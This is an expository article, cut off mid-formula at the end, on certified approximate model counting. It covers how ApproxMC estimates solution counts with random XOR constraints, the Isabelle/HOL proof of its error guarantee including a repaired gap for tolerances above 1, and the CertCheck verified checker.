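# Formally certified approximate model counting and trust in reported counts

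## What a reported count claims and where it can go wrong

Model counting is the problem of finding how many true/false assignments to the variables of a Boolean formula make the formula true. Engineers use it when a yes-or-no answer is not enough, for example when they want to know how likely a power grid is to fail, or for how many inputs a neural network violates a safety property. Exact counters return the number itself, while approximate counters, of which ApproxMC is the leading one, return an estimate with a probabilistic guarantee on its error. In both cases the user receives an integer and cannot tell from the integer alone whether it is wrong. Certified model counting tries to solve this problem by having the counter supply evidence for its number and a second program check that evidence.

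### Formulas, solutions and projections

Most counters take formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF). A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause is an OR of literals, and a CNF formula is an AND of clauses. An assignment that makes every clause true is a model, or solution, of the formula, and the model count is the number of models. Fichte and Hecher (2025), in *The Model Counting Competitions 2021–2023*, work through the formula

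$$F = (a \lor b) \land (c \lor d).$$

Three of the four ways to set $a$ and $b$ satisfy the first clause, and three of the four ways to set $c$ and $d$ satisfy the second. So $F$ has $3 \times 3 = 9$ models among its 16 assignments.

Often only some of the variables matter. Two solutions then count separately only if they differ on at least one variable in the projection set $S$. With $S = \{a, d\}$ the projected count of $F$ is 4, because every setting of $a$ and $d$ extends to a solution when $b$ and $c$ are true. With $S = \{a, b\}$ it is 3, because $a$ and $b$ cannot both be false. Fichte and Hecher's printed working chooses $\{a, d\}$ in the text but uses $\{a, b\}$ in the calculation, and the result is still 4, so a reader cannot detect the mistake from the result alone.

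The count also depends on which variables are declared. Fichte and Szeider (2026) point out in *count-catcher* that a variable that occurs in no clause doubles the count. For example, declaring a fifth variable $e$ alongside $F$ without using it makes the count 18.

Counting is also hard, which is why approximate counters exist. The problem is #P-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Zhang, Ge and Ma (2020), in *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints*, report that counting is widely believed to be significantly harder than deciding whether a solution exists. Counting stays hard even for formulas like $F$, which have two literals per clause and for which deciding is easy.

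### From a binarized network to a count

A binarized neural network (BNN) has weights of +1 or −1, and the value of each neuron is a single bit. A neuron with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, weights $w_i$ and an integer bias $b$ outputs true exactly when $\sum w_i x_i + b \ge 0$. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) rewrite this as a condition on how many literals are true. Since $-x$ equals $\neg x - 1$, an input with weight −1 turns into a negated literal and raises the threshold by one. Their example is

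$$x_1 + \neg x_2 + x_3 \ge 2 \;\leftrightarrow\; x_4,$$

which corresponds to weights +1, −1, +1 and bias −1. In words, $x_4$ is true exactly when at least two of the literals $x_1$, $\neg x_2$, $x_3$ are true. A neuron in this form is a BNN constraint.

This one neuron can serve as a complete network with three input bits and one output bit. On the reference input $(1, 0, 1)$, all three literals are true, so the output is 1. The usual robustness property concerns inputs that differ from the reference in at most $r$ bits (those within Hamming distance $r$) and give a different output. For $r = 1$ there are none, because flipping one bit still leaves two true literals. For $r = 2$, flipping any two bits leaves only one true literal and changes the output, so the count is 3 out of the seven inputs within that distance.

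A yes-or-no verifier would report only "not robust" at $r = 2$. Yang and colleagues think such answers may not be very informative, because training is statistical and one should expect some adversarial inputs in any network. Knowing how many there are is more useful.

A standard counter needs the network and the property written as clauses. The small neuron can be written in six clauses, including $(\neg x_4 \lor x_1 \lor \neg x_2)$. Translating a neuron with hundreds of inputs this way can take an astronomical number of clauses, so encoders add helper variables. Yang and colleagues warn that even with these variables, a network of a few hundred neurons can produce a formula with millions of variables and clauses.

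Helper variables are harmless when the question is whether a solution exists. For a count they need care. Take $(p \land q) \lor (u \land v)$, which has 7 solutions. An encoder might add helpers $g$ and $h$ and write

$$(\neg g \lor p)(\neg g \lor q)(\neg h \lor u)(\neg h \lor v)(g \lor h).$$

This formula has 9 solutions, because $g$ and $h$ can take three different settings when $p$, $q$, $u$ and $v$ are all true. Projecting on the four original variables brings the count back to 7. Suppose the encoder omits the clause $(\neg g \lor q)$. The formula is satisfiable with or without it, so a satisfiability test does not detect the error, but the projected count is now 10.

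In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019), Baluta, Shen and colleagues, who built the first BNN counting tool, NPAQ, state the condition an encoding must meet. Every solution of the original must extend to a solution of the encoding, and every solution of the encoding, restricted to the original variables, must solve the original. If both hold, the count projected onto $S$ equals the count the user wanted. For a robustness question, $S$ consists of the network's input bits.

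Trained BNNs usually contain real-valued constants from batch normalization, a rescaling between layers, and the encoder has to turn these into whole-number thresholds before it produces any clauses. In one example from Baluta and colleagues, a neuron fires when the sum of its three input bits is at least 1.065. The encoder rounds this threshold up to 2, which doesn't change when the neuron fires, because the sum is always an integer. Four of the eight possible inputs then make the neuron fire, whereas rounding down to 1 would raise that number to seven.

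### How ApproxMC arrives at its number

*A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013) introduced ApproxMC, which randomly divides the set of solutions into many small parts of roughly equal size, counts the solutions in one part, and multiplies by the number of parts. Developers have since re-engineered it several times but kept this core idea.

The program cuts down the set of solutions with XOR constraints. To make one, it flips a coin for each variable in $S$ to decide whether the variable belongs to a random subset, then flips one more coin to decide whether the number of true variables in that subset must be odd or even. Each solution satisfies the constraint with probability 1/2. Two solutions that differ on $S$ satisfy it independently of each other, which limits how far the size of the remaining set tends to stray from its average.

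Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, outline the procedure roughly as follows.

1. Ask a satisfiability solver (SAT solver) for solutions, one after another, up to a threshold that depends on the tolerance. If the solutions run out first, return their exact number and stop.
2. Otherwise start a round. Draw random XOR constraints and find the smallest number $m$ of them that leaves fewer solutions than the threshold. The solutions that remain form a cell.
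3. Count the cell. If it holds $c$ solutions, the estimate of this round is $2^m \times c$, because $m$ constraints divide the solutions into $2^m$ cells.
4. Repeat with fresh constraints and report the median of the estimates.

The 2013 version raised $m$ one step at a time. The current one finds it with far fewer solver calls.

The formula $F$ is small enough that we can work out every case for a single constraint, though ApproxMC would simply list the nine solutions in step 1. Requiring that exactly one of $a$ and $c$ be true keeps 4 solutions and gives an estimate of 8. The opposite requirement keeps the other 5 and gives 10. With four variables there are 32 equally likely XOR constraints. Of these, 18 give an estimate of 8 or 10, and 12 give 6 or 12. The remaining two come from the empty subset and give 0 or 18. Most single rounds therefore give an estimate near 9, and the median is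 meant to discard the few that are far off. With nine rounds, the median can be bad only if at least five of them are.

Two parameters turn this into a guarantee. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ says how far the reported count may lie from the true one, as a factor. The failure probability $\delta$ says how often it may lie further away. Tan and colleagues write $|\mathrm{sol}(F)_{\downarrow S}|$ for the true projected count and $c$ for the count that ApproxMC finally reports:

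$$\Pr\left[\frac{|\mathrm{sol}(F)_{\downarrow S}|}{1+\varepsilon} \;\le\; c \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)\,|\mathrm{sol}(F)_{\downarrow S}|\right] \;\ge\; 1-\delta.$$

With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the reported count lies within a factor $1 + \varepsilon$ of the true count. Common settings are $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$, which give a threshold of 73 and nine rounds. These settings allow wide error. Tan and colleagues print a run that returns 184 for a formula with 180 solutions, but any integer from 100 to 324 would have been within the tolerance, and up to one run in five may fall outside that range.

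The probability in the guarantee is over the program's random bits, with the formula $F$ fixed, so the guarantee holds for each formula separately and does not rely on typical inputs. It describes the procedure before the bits are drawn. Someone given the count 184 knows that it came from a procedure that misses in at most a fifth of runs, but can't tell from the count whether this run was a miss.

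A reported count is therefore incomplete without its tolerance. Fichte and Hecher describe a case from the 2021 competition, where a collection of solvers that included ApproxMC answered 74 instances in the projected track. The organisers refused to credit 22 of the answers because the counts fell outside the track's 1% margin, although they were well within the factor usually assumed for approximate counting. After long discussions, the organisers rewrote the rules, and from 2022 they ranked exact and approximate counters separately.

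### Why a count is harder to check than a yes or no

A SAT solver can support a satisfiable result by printing a satisfying assignment, which anyone can check clause by clause. It can support an unsatisfiable result with an UNSAT proof, a derivation ending in a contradiction that another program can check step by step. A count reported as a single integer comes with no such evidence. Listing the solutions would provide it, but this is practical only for small counts. There are 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 Latin squares of order 8 (grids in which every row and column contains each of eight symbols once), which is far too many to list.

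Some wrong counts have gone uncorrected for years. Fichte and Szeider recall that Norton's 1939 count of the reduced Latin squares of order 7 (those whose first row and column are in standard order) was not corrected until 1948, and that McKay corrected a 1996 count of closed knight's tours on the chessboard a year after it appeared. Software still produces wrong counts. *The Model Counting Competition 2020* (2020) describes cases in which two solvers, including exact ones, gave different results for the same instance. The organisers suggested that the field develop ways to prove that a count is correct.

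Agreement between several counters is some evidence that a count is correct, but the counters are not all independent. Fichte and Hecher trace both GANAK and SharpSAT-TD, two of the strongest, back to the older SharpSAT. All the counters are also given the same formula, so if the encoding is wrong, they will agree on the wrong answer. Agreement between approximate counters is weaker evidence, because at $\varepsilon = 0.8$ two reported counts can differ by a factor of 3.24 and both be within tolerance, so only a gross error would stand out.

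That leaves two remedies. The first is to prove once that the program is correct for every input, using a proof assistant such as Isabelle/HOL, HOL4 or Lean, which accepts a theorem only if every step follows from its logic. Tan and colleagues note that this approach is hard to scale. SAT solvers are large and heavily optimised, and each new optimisation would need new proof work.

The second remedy leaves the solver unverified and checks each answer. Along with the answer, the solver writes a certificate, which is data that a separate program, the checker, uses to accept or reject the answer. Developers can then change the solver freely. If a bug produces a wrong answer, a correct checker rejects it, so the user loses a run but is not misled. This remedy is the usual one for solvers because a checker is much simpler than the search it checks, which makes it feasible to prove the checker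 correct. A checker with such a proof is called verified. An unverified checker may itself have bugs. Fichte and Szeider found one that reported wrong counts on 7 of 91 certificates.

Because the algorithm is randomized, its $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee is a statement about all possible runs, and no record of a single run can establish it. Tan and colleagues therefore combine a proof in Isabelle/HOL that the algorithm has this guarantee with certificates for the steps of the individual run.

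### The links between network and number

The user still has to trust something, however good the evidence is. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted answer's stated guarantee to hold. It always includes the logic of the proof assistant and the computer that runs the checker, and it often includes a compiler or a file reader.

Six links connect a neural network to the count reported about it. A proof may cover a link, a checker may test it in every run, or it may belong to the trusted base.

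| Link | What has to hold | How a fault can move the count |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Each input that violates the property matches exactly one projected solution of the formula | A forgotten clause turns 7 into 10, as in the example with $g$ and $h$ |
| Algorithm | The procedure has the stated $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ for its threshold and its number of rounds | With too few rounds, counts miss the tolerance more often than $\delta$ permits |
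| Random bits | The bits are uniform and independent | Constraints keep more or fewer than half of the solutions on average, while the program still multiplies by $2^m$ |
| Solver | Every solution it lists is genuine, and it overlooks none in the cell | A solver that stops after 10 of 60 solutions shrinks the estimate of that round to a sixth |
| Arithmetic | Scaling, medians and, in exact counters, sums and products are right for very large integers | A number format with 36 significant digits rounds off the rest of a longer count |
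| Output | The number reaches the reader with its projection set, its tolerance and its failure probability | A reader takes an estimate for an exact count, or a logarithm for the count itself |

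## The proof of ApproxMC's guarantee in Isabelle/HOL

Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, who invented ApproxMC, published a pen-and-paper proof of its $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee in 2016. Tan and colleagues rebuilt that proof in Isabelle/HOL. *Approximate Model Counting* (Tan and Yang, 2025) contains the full development and is in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle-checked proofs. The proof covers the algorithm link between network and number by showing that the procedure, with its particular threshold and number of rounds, achieves the stated $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. It doesn't depend on the formula or the run, so it only has to be done once.

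Someone who trusts Isabelle can skip the proof steps. They still have to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, because Isabelle cannot check whether the theorem is the one the user wanted.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem, which Tan and Yang call approxmc_sound, assumes that $0 < \delta < 1$, that $0 < \varepsilon \le 1$, and that the projection set $S$ is finite. Under these assumptions, ApproxMC returns a count between $N/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $(1+\varepsilon)N$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $N = |\mathrm{sol}(F)_{\downarrow S}|$ is the true projected count.

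In Isabelle, ApproxMC is a mathematical function whose value is a probability distribution over natural numbers. *Theory ApproxMCAnalysis*, the file in the archive entry that assembles the final theorem, defines it as the procedure outlined earlier, but with the true cell sizes in place of a solver's answers. Each round draws $|S| - 1$ random XOR constraints and takes the smallest $m \ge 1$ for which the first $m$ constraints leave fewer solutions than the threshold. If no such $m$ exists, the round's estimate is $2^{|S|}$.

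The proof assumes nothing about the size or difficulty of $F$, which can even be unsatisfiable. In that case, $N = 0$ and the function returns 0 without starting a round.

$F$ doesn't have to be a CNF formula either. Tan and colleagues carry out the proof in what Isabelle calls a locale, a proof context with open parameters that someone can fill in later. Here the parameters are a function that gives the solutions of a formula and a function that adds an XOR constraint $X$ to a formula. The proof requires one equation to connect them:

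$$\mathrm{sol}(F + X) = \mathrm{sol}(F) \cap \{\,w : w \text{ satisfies } X\,\}.$$

Anyone who proves this equation for a new kind of formula, such as one with BNN constraints, gets the whole guarantee without redoing any probability theory. Tan and Yang fill in the parameters with formulas that contain both clauses and XOR constraints, following the input format of the SAT solver CryptoMiniSat. An encoder that turned each long XOR into clauses with helper variables would violate the equation, because the new clauses would also rule out assignments that satisfy the XOR but set the helpers wrongly.

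### One round on a formula with a million solutions

Most of the proof shows that a single round misses the tolerance with probability at most 0.36. As an example, suppose that $N = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.8$, which gives a threshold of 73.

Each constraint keeps a given solution with probability 1/2. The expected number of solutions after $i$ constraints is therefore

$$\mu_i = \frac{N}{2^i}.$$

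In the example, $\mu_{12} \approx 244$, $\mu_{13} \approx 122$, $\mu_{14} \approx 61$ and $\mu_{15} \approx 30.5$. Let $X_i$ be the number of solutions that actually remain after $i$ constraints. $X_i$ never increases as $i$ grows, because each new constraint can only remove solutions from the previous cell.

The estimate $2^m X_m$ is within tolerance exactly when $X_m$ is within a factor $1 + \varepsilon$ of $\mu_m$. The proof tracks three kinds of event:

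- $T_i$: the cell is below the threshold, $X_i < \mathrm{thresh}$.
- $L_i$: the cell is too small, $X_i < \mu_i/(1+\varepsilon)$.
- $U_i$: the cell is too large, $X_i \ge \mu_i\left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\right)$.

The definition of $U_i$ is stricter than the tolerance requires. With $\varepsilon = 0.8$, it counts a cell as too large at 1.44 times the expected size, although the tolerance allows 1.8 times. The stricter definition lets a single inequality bound both $L_i$ and $U_i$. Because $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ equals $1 - \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, both mean that the cell differs from its expected size by at least the fraction $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of that size, below it for $L_i$ and above it for $U_i$.

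A round can stop at any $m$ from 1 to $|S| - 1$, and it could fail at each of them. To avoid dealing with all of these separately, the proof singles out an index $m^*$ around which rounds should stop. It satisfies

$$\mu_{m^*-1}\left(1 + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\right) \;>\; \mathrm{thresh} \;\ge\; \mu_{m^*}\left(1 + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\right).$$

In the example, $m^* = 15$, since $1.44 \times 61$ is about 88 and $1.44 \times 30.5$ is about 44. We now consider where a failed round stopped.

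- If it stopped at 12 or earlier, then $X_{12}$ is below 73 as well, because cells only shrink. So $T_{12}$ happened.
- If it stopped at 13 or 14, the cell has fewer than 73 solutions. To be too large it would need at least 177 or 89. So it must be too small, and $L_{13}$ or $L_{14}$ happened.
- If it stopped at 15, then $L_{15}$ or $U_{15}$ happened.
- If it went past 15, or never stopped, then $X_{15}$ is at least 73. That is already too large for a cell with an expected size of 30.5, so $U_{15}$ happened.

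Every failure is therefore covered by four events, and Tan and colleagues bound the probability of each.

| Event | What it means in the example | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| $T_{m^*-3}$ | At most 72 solutions remain after 12 constraints (expected: 244) | 1/62.5 = 0.0160 |
| $L_{m^*-2}$ | At most 67 remain after 13 constraints (expected: 122) | 1/20.68 ≈ 0.0484 |
| $L_{m^*-1}$ | At most 33 remain after 14 constraints (expected: 61) | 1/10.84 ≈ 0.0923 |
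| $L_{m^*} \cup U_{m^*}$ | At most 16 or at least 45 remain after 15 constraints (expected: 30.5) | 1/4.92 ≈ 0.2033 |

The bounds add up to 0.3599, just under 0.36. Adding them is valid even though the events depend heavily on one another, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

For small counts, some of these indices would be negative. A formula with 180 solutions has $m^* = 2$, so $m^* - 3$ is $-1$. Subtraction of natural numbers in Isabelle stops at zero, so $T_{m^*-3}$ becomes $T_0$. This event is impossible because the procedure only starts a round if $N$ is at least the threshold. Tan and Yang prove this as a separate lemma, together with the matching facts for $L_0$ and $U_0$. The Isabelle proof has to cover this case, which a pen-and-paper proof could skip.

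### Why pairwise independence is enough

The four bounds rest on the mean and the variance of $X_i$. We can write $X_i$ as a sum of $N$ indicator variables, one per solution, each equal to 1 if its solution survives the first $i$ constraints. The mean of the sum is $\mu_i$ whether or not the indicators are independent. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus a covariance term for each pair, and pairwise independence makes every covariance zero. What remains is

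$$\mathrm{Var}(X_i) = N \cdot 2^{-i}\left(1 - 2^{-i}\right) \le \mu_i.$$

The standard deviation of a cell's size is at most the square root of its expected size. The calculation does not use independence among three or more solutions.

Random XOR constraints give pairwise independence. Two solutions that count separately must differ on some variable $x$ in $S$. With all the other coin flips fixed, the flip that decides whether $x$ joins the random subset determines whether the solution with $x$ true satisfies the constraint, but does not affect the solution with $x$ false. The coin flip for odd or even ensures that each solution satisfies the constraint with probability 1/2. Both therefore satisfy it with probability 1/4, and both satisfy $i$ constraints with probability $1/4^i$.

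From here the proof uses two standard inequalities. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a quantity strays from its mean in either direction, and here it gives

$$\Pr\left[\,|X_i - \mu_i| \ge \tfrac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\,\mu_i\,\right] \;\le\; \frac{(1 + 1/\varepsilon)^2}{\mu_i}.$$

The other is a version of the Paley–Zygmund inequality. It only limits how often the quantity falls too low, and gives a better bound for that case. For any $\beta \le 1$,

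$$\Pr\left[X_i \le \beta \mu_i\right] \;\le\; \frac{1}{1 + (1-\beta)^2 \mu_i}.$$

The threshold is at least $9.84\,(1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon})(1 + 1/\varepsilon)^2$. This and the definition of $m^*$ give $\mu_{m^*-1} > 9.84\,(1 + 1/\varepsilon)^2$. All four bounds follow from this inequality, since each added constraint halves the expected size.

At $m^*$ the expected size is more than $4.92\,(1+1/\varepsilon)^2$, and Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound of $1/4.92$. With $\beta = 1/(1+\varepsilon)$, the factor $(1-\beta)^2$ in the one-sided inequality cancels $(1+1/\varepsilon)^2$, so the bound for $L_{m^*-1}$ is $1/(1 + 9.84) = 1/10.84$. For $L_{m^*-2}$ the expected size doubles again, and the bound is $1/(1 + 19.68) = 1/20.68$.

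The bound on $T_{m^*-3}$ takes one more step, because that event compares the cell with the threshold and not with its own expected size. The definition of $m^*$ puts the threshold below $\mu_{m^*-1}(1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon})$, and $\mu_{m^*-1}$ is a quarter of $\mu_{m^*-3}$. If $\varepsilon \le 1$, the factor in brackets is at most 3/2, so the threshold is below $\frac{3}{8}\mu_{m^*-3}$. Also $1 + 1/\varepsilon$ is at least 2, so $\mu_{m^*-3}$ is more than $4 \times 9.84 \times 4 = 157.44$. Setting $\beta = 3/8$ gives

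$$\frac{1}{1 + (5/8)^2 \times 157.44} = \frac{1}{62.5}.$$

This is the only one of the four bounds that needs the assumption $\varepsilon \le 1$.

The failure bound of 0.36 per round is weak. Much stronger inequalities exist for sums of fully independent variables, but XOR constraints don't produce such variables. For example, any XOR constraint satisfied by three of the four settings 00, 01, 10 and 11 of two variables is also satisfied by the fourth. All four therefore satisfy a random constraint with probability 1/8, whereas full independence would give 1/16. ApproxMC gets the rest of its reliability by repeating rounds.

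### Independence among three solutions

Tan and colleagues also prove that XOR constraints are 3-universal, which is more than the counting proof needs. For any three different assignments, each of the eight possibilities for which of them satisfy a random constraint has probability 1/8. The pairwise result follows as a corollary. Their proof of 3-universality is a new combinatorial one that works directly with sets of variables, although linear algebra over the two-element field would also work.

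Three assignments can be represented by the sets $u$, $v$ and $w$ of variables they make true. In the first case, some variable belongs to exactly one of these sets, say $w$. The coin flip that decides whether this variable joins the random subset then determines the outcome for $w$ and does not affect $u$ or $v$. The desired outcome for $u$ and $v$ has probability 1/4 by the pairwise argument, and the extra coin flip halves this, so the desired outcome for all three has probability 1/8.

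Otherwise every variable belongs to none of the three sets, to two of them, or to all three. Let $A$ contain the variables that only $u$ and $v$ share, $B$ those that only $v$ and $w$ share, $C$ those that only $u$ and $w$ share, and $I$ those in all three. At most one of $A$, $B$ and $C$ can be empty, because two of the assignments would be equal if two were empty. For each non-empty region, the random subset is equally likely to contain an even or an odd number of its variables, independently of the other regions. The coin for odd or even has the same effect for $I$, even if $I$ is empty.

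If one of $A$, $B$ and $C$ is empty, the desired outcome fixes the three remaining parities and has probability 1/8. If none is empty, exactly two combinations of the four parities produce the desired outcome, each with probability 1/16, so the total is again 1/8.

For example, let $u = \{x, y\}$, $v = \{y, z\}$ and $w = \{x, z\}$, and consider a random constraint on $x$, $y$ and $z$. If the constraint requires an odd number, all three satisfy it only if the random subset contains exactly one variable from each of $u$, $v$ and $w$, which is impossible. If it requires an even number, the subset must be empty or $\{x, y, z\}$. All three therefore satisfy 2 of the 16 equally likely constraints.

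### Why nine rounds

Each round lands within the tolerance with probability at least 0.64. The median of nine estimates can be wrong only if at most four of them are good, and the probability of that is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{4} \binom{9}{i}\, 0.64^{\,i}\; 0.36^{\,9-i} \;\approx\; 0.189.$$

This is below $\delta = 0.2$, so nine rounds are enough. The sum is too high for smaller odd numbers of rounds: about 0.217 for seven, 0.251 for five, 0.295 for three and 0.36 for one. An even number of rounds gives a higher sum than the odd number just below it, because the bound counts a tie as a failure. For eight rounds the sum is 0.315. Tan and Yang define a search that counts up from 0 until the sum drops below $\delta$, and for $\delta = 0.2$ it stops at nine.

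Isabelle's libraries already contained a simpler bound, which requires at least $\ln(1/\delta)/(2 \times 0.14^2)$ rounds, where 0.14 is the margin by which 0.64 exceeds one half. For $\delta = 0.2$, that is 42 rounds. The binomial sum is a tighter analysis of the same median and requires fewer than a quarter as many. This saving matters more when someone also wants to check the run afterwards, since each round adds solver calls to check.

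The formal definition takes a proposed number of rounds as an extra input. It uses that number if the corresponding binomial sum is below $\delta$ and otherwise uses the number given by the simpler formula. For $\delta = 0.2$, it accepts a proposal of nine rounds but replaces a proposal of five with 42. The theorem therefore holds for any proposal, and the proof doesn't need to show that the proposed number is the best one.

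The binomial formula requires the exact probability of a good round, but 0.64 is only a lower bound, so *Theory ApproxMCAnalysis* includes a lemma that the sum can only shrink when that probability rises. The result is also pessimistic because it counts any five bad rounds as a failure, even though the median would still be within the tolerance if three estimates were too low and two were too high.

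The median step requires the nine rounds to be fully independent of each other, whereas the analysis of a single round needs only pairwise independence between solutions. If a program reused the same random bits in every round, all nine estimates would be identical, and the proof could establish only the single-round bound of 0.36.

### Why the threshold is 73

The threshold formula printed in the paper by Tan and colleagues is $9.84\,(1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon})(1 + 1/\varepsilon)^2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.8$ this is $9.84 \times 1.444 \times 5.0625 \approx 71.96$, yet their worked example uses 73. The formal definition explains the difference:

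$$\mathrm{thresh} = \left\lceil\, 1 + 9.84\left(1 + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\right)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 \right\rceil.$$

Adding 1 gives 72.96, which rounds up to 73. A cell must have fewer solutions than this threshold, so it can have at most 72. The failure bounds require only that the threshold be at least 71.96, so the extra 1 is unnecessary and 72 would have worked too.

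The threshold grows quickly as the tolerance gets tighter, because it includes the factor $(1 + 1/\varepsilon)^2$. It is 1,300 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 101,373 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A user who wants a certified count to within 1% would have to let ApproxMC list up to 101,372 solutions in a single cell in every round.

### What changed between paper and proof assistant

Formal proofs about randomized algorithms existed well before this one. Joe Hurd verified the Miller–Rabin primality test in the HOL proof assistant in the early 2000s. Emin Karayel later used Isabelle/HOL to verify algorithms that estimate statistics of a data stream and, like ApproxMC, combine random hashing, a variance bound and a median. Tan and Yang could build on existing Isabelle libraries for universal hash families, concentration inequalities and the median method. Most of what they had to add was specific to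 XOR constraints and to ApproxMC.

The formal proof follows the 2016 argument closely but departs from it in a few places, including the definition of $m^*$. The pen-and-paper proof chose this index explicitly. Tan and colleagues define it implicitly, as some index with the properties the proof uses, and then show that one exists. At $i = 0$, the quantity $\mu_i(1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon})$ is above the threshold because $N$ itself is at least the threshold. At $i = |S| - 1$, $\mu_i$ is at most 2 because $S$ allows at most $2^{|S|}$ projected solutions, so the quantity is below 4, and the threshold is always more than 4. The quantity must therefore drop below the threshold somewhere in between, and $m^*$ is the index where it does. The implicit definition avoids calculations with logarithms and rounding, which are tedious to do formally.

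The more interesting change is the condition $\varepsilon \le 1$. Tan and colleagues found that the lemma behind the bound 1/62.5 had left it out. Without the condition, the factor $1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$ can be anything below 2, so the best available statement is that the threshold lies below half of $\mu_{m^*-3}$. The expected size $\mu_{m^*-3}$ may also be as low as about 39.4. The bound then weakens from 1/62.5 to

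$$\frac{1}{1 + (1/2)^2 \times 39.36} = \frac{1}{10.84}.$$

The four bounds now add up to about 0.436, which Tan and Yang state as 0.44. At that rate, a run of nine rounds could fail with probability up to 0.355, far above the 0.2 the user asked for. Getting back below 0.2 would take roughly fifty rounds by the same binomial calculation.

Because of this gap, the published argument didn't establish ApproxMC's guarantee with the stated constants when $\varepsilon$ is above 1, though the guarantee may still hold there. The gap doesn't affect the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.8$. The lemma had been in print for years, and the missing condition is easy to overlook because every step looks right to a reader who has a small tolerance in mind. In Isabelle, the step from $1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$ to 3/2 fails until someone adds the condition.

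The theorem about the certificate checker, certcheck_sound, requires $\varepsilon > 0$ but not $\varepsilon \le 1$. The archive entry handles larger values with a function called mk_eps, which replaces any $\varepsilon$ above 1 by 1 and leaves smaller values alone. A user who asks for $\varepsilon = 3$, a factor of 4, therefore gets a procedure that stays within a factor of 2, with a threshold of 61. An estimate within a factor of 2 is also within a factor of 4, so the requested guarantee still holds. *Theory ApproxMCAnalysis* proves this as a corollary for all positive $\varepsilon$, and the checker makes the same replacement before it does anything else.

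This repair adds little computation. If $\varepsilon = 3$ were taken literally, the threshold would be 32 instead of 61, making the cells about half as large. But the proof would have only the weaker bound for each round, and the roughly fifty rounds would take far more computation than the smaller cells save.

### A theorem about a specification

The function in the theorem is a specification of ApproxMC and differs from the program of that name. It defines the size of a cell as the cardinality of the cell's set of solutions. It uses no SAT solver or search, and nobody could run it on a formula of realistic size. Its coin flips are exactly fair and independent by definition. Nothing in the theorem connects this function to the ApproxMC program, which gets its cell sizes from a SAT solver and its coin flips from a random number generator. A bug in the program could therefore make its counts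 wrong without making the theorem false.

Some differences between the specification and the program are harmless. The specification tries $m = 1, 2, 3$ and so on, whereas the program tries values out of order to find $m$ with fewer solver calls. Because cells only shrink as $m$ increases, there is exactly one $m$ at which the cell drops below the threshold, so both searches return the same estimate.

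A program can also draw all the XOR constraints for all rounds before the run begins, since *Theory ApproxMCAnalysis* proves that this gives the same distribution as drawing them along the way. Once the random bits are fixed, the specification assigns exactly one number to the formula and those bits. Each run can then be judged on its own, by whether the program returned that number.

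## CertCheck: checking one run of the counter

Tan and colleagues built two programs to check whether a run returned the number the specification assigns to its formula and random bits. ApproxMCCert is a version of ApproxMC that writes a certificate along with its count, and CertCheck is the verified checker that reads the certificate.

### Why randomized algorithms seemed to resist certification

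A certificate normally proves that an answer is correct. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of testing whether a graph is bipartite, meaning that its vertices can be colored with two colors so that every edge joins different colors. A program can support a "yes" with such a coloring and a "no" with a cycle of odd length. Anyone can check either one without knowing how the program found it.

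They argue that this does not carry over to Monte Carlo algorithms, which run in bounded time but sometimes give a wrong answer. Suppose such an algorithm is right with probability at least 3/4 and could also produce certificates that a deterministic checker can test in about the same time. A user could then rerun the algorithm until the checker accepts, which would take at most 4/3 runs on average and always give a right answer. Certificates would therefore remove the error from any Monte Carlo algorithm with little extra computation, which is too much to expect in general.

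For ApproxMC, the certificate would have to prove that a count such as 184 lies within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. A run of the program produces only facts about nine small cells, which don't prove this. We can use them to estimate the true count only because random constraints picked the cells.

McConnell and colleagues suggested two ways around the problem. One is to verify the program itself, since Monte Carlo algorithms are often simple. The other is to accept a checker that sometimes errs. For example, a checker can test a matrix product $AB = C$ over the two-element field by multiplying both sides by a random vector and comparing the results. A wrong product passes at most half the time. The first suggestion works for the algorithm behind ApproxMC, which is short, but not for the SAT solver it uses.

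Meel, Chakraborty and Akshay still wrote in *Auditable Algorithms for Approximate Model Counting* (December 2023) that a single run of a randomized algorithm cannot have a meaningful certificate of correctness. Meel also co-wrote the CertCheck paper, which appeared a few months later.

CertCheck is consistent with the argument because it certifies a weaker statement. An accepted certificate shows that the specification returns 184 for these particular random bits, not that 184 is within tolerance. Someone who reruns the counter until CertCheck accepts can therefore still get a count outside the tolerance. The theorem in Isabelle addresses accuracy by bounding how often the specification itself misses the tolerance. Tan and colleagues call this approach verification modulo randomness, since the conclusion holds only if the random bits are properly random.

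### The random bits come first

A tool the user trusts draws all the random bits before the counter starts. ApproxMCCert and CertCheck both receive these bits and build the same XOR constraints from them, so CertCheck never takes a constraint from the certificate.

Each constraint needs one bit per variable in $S$ and one more for odd or even. A round has $|S| - 1$ constraints, so $t$ rounds need

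$$t\,(|S|-1)\,(|S|+1)$$

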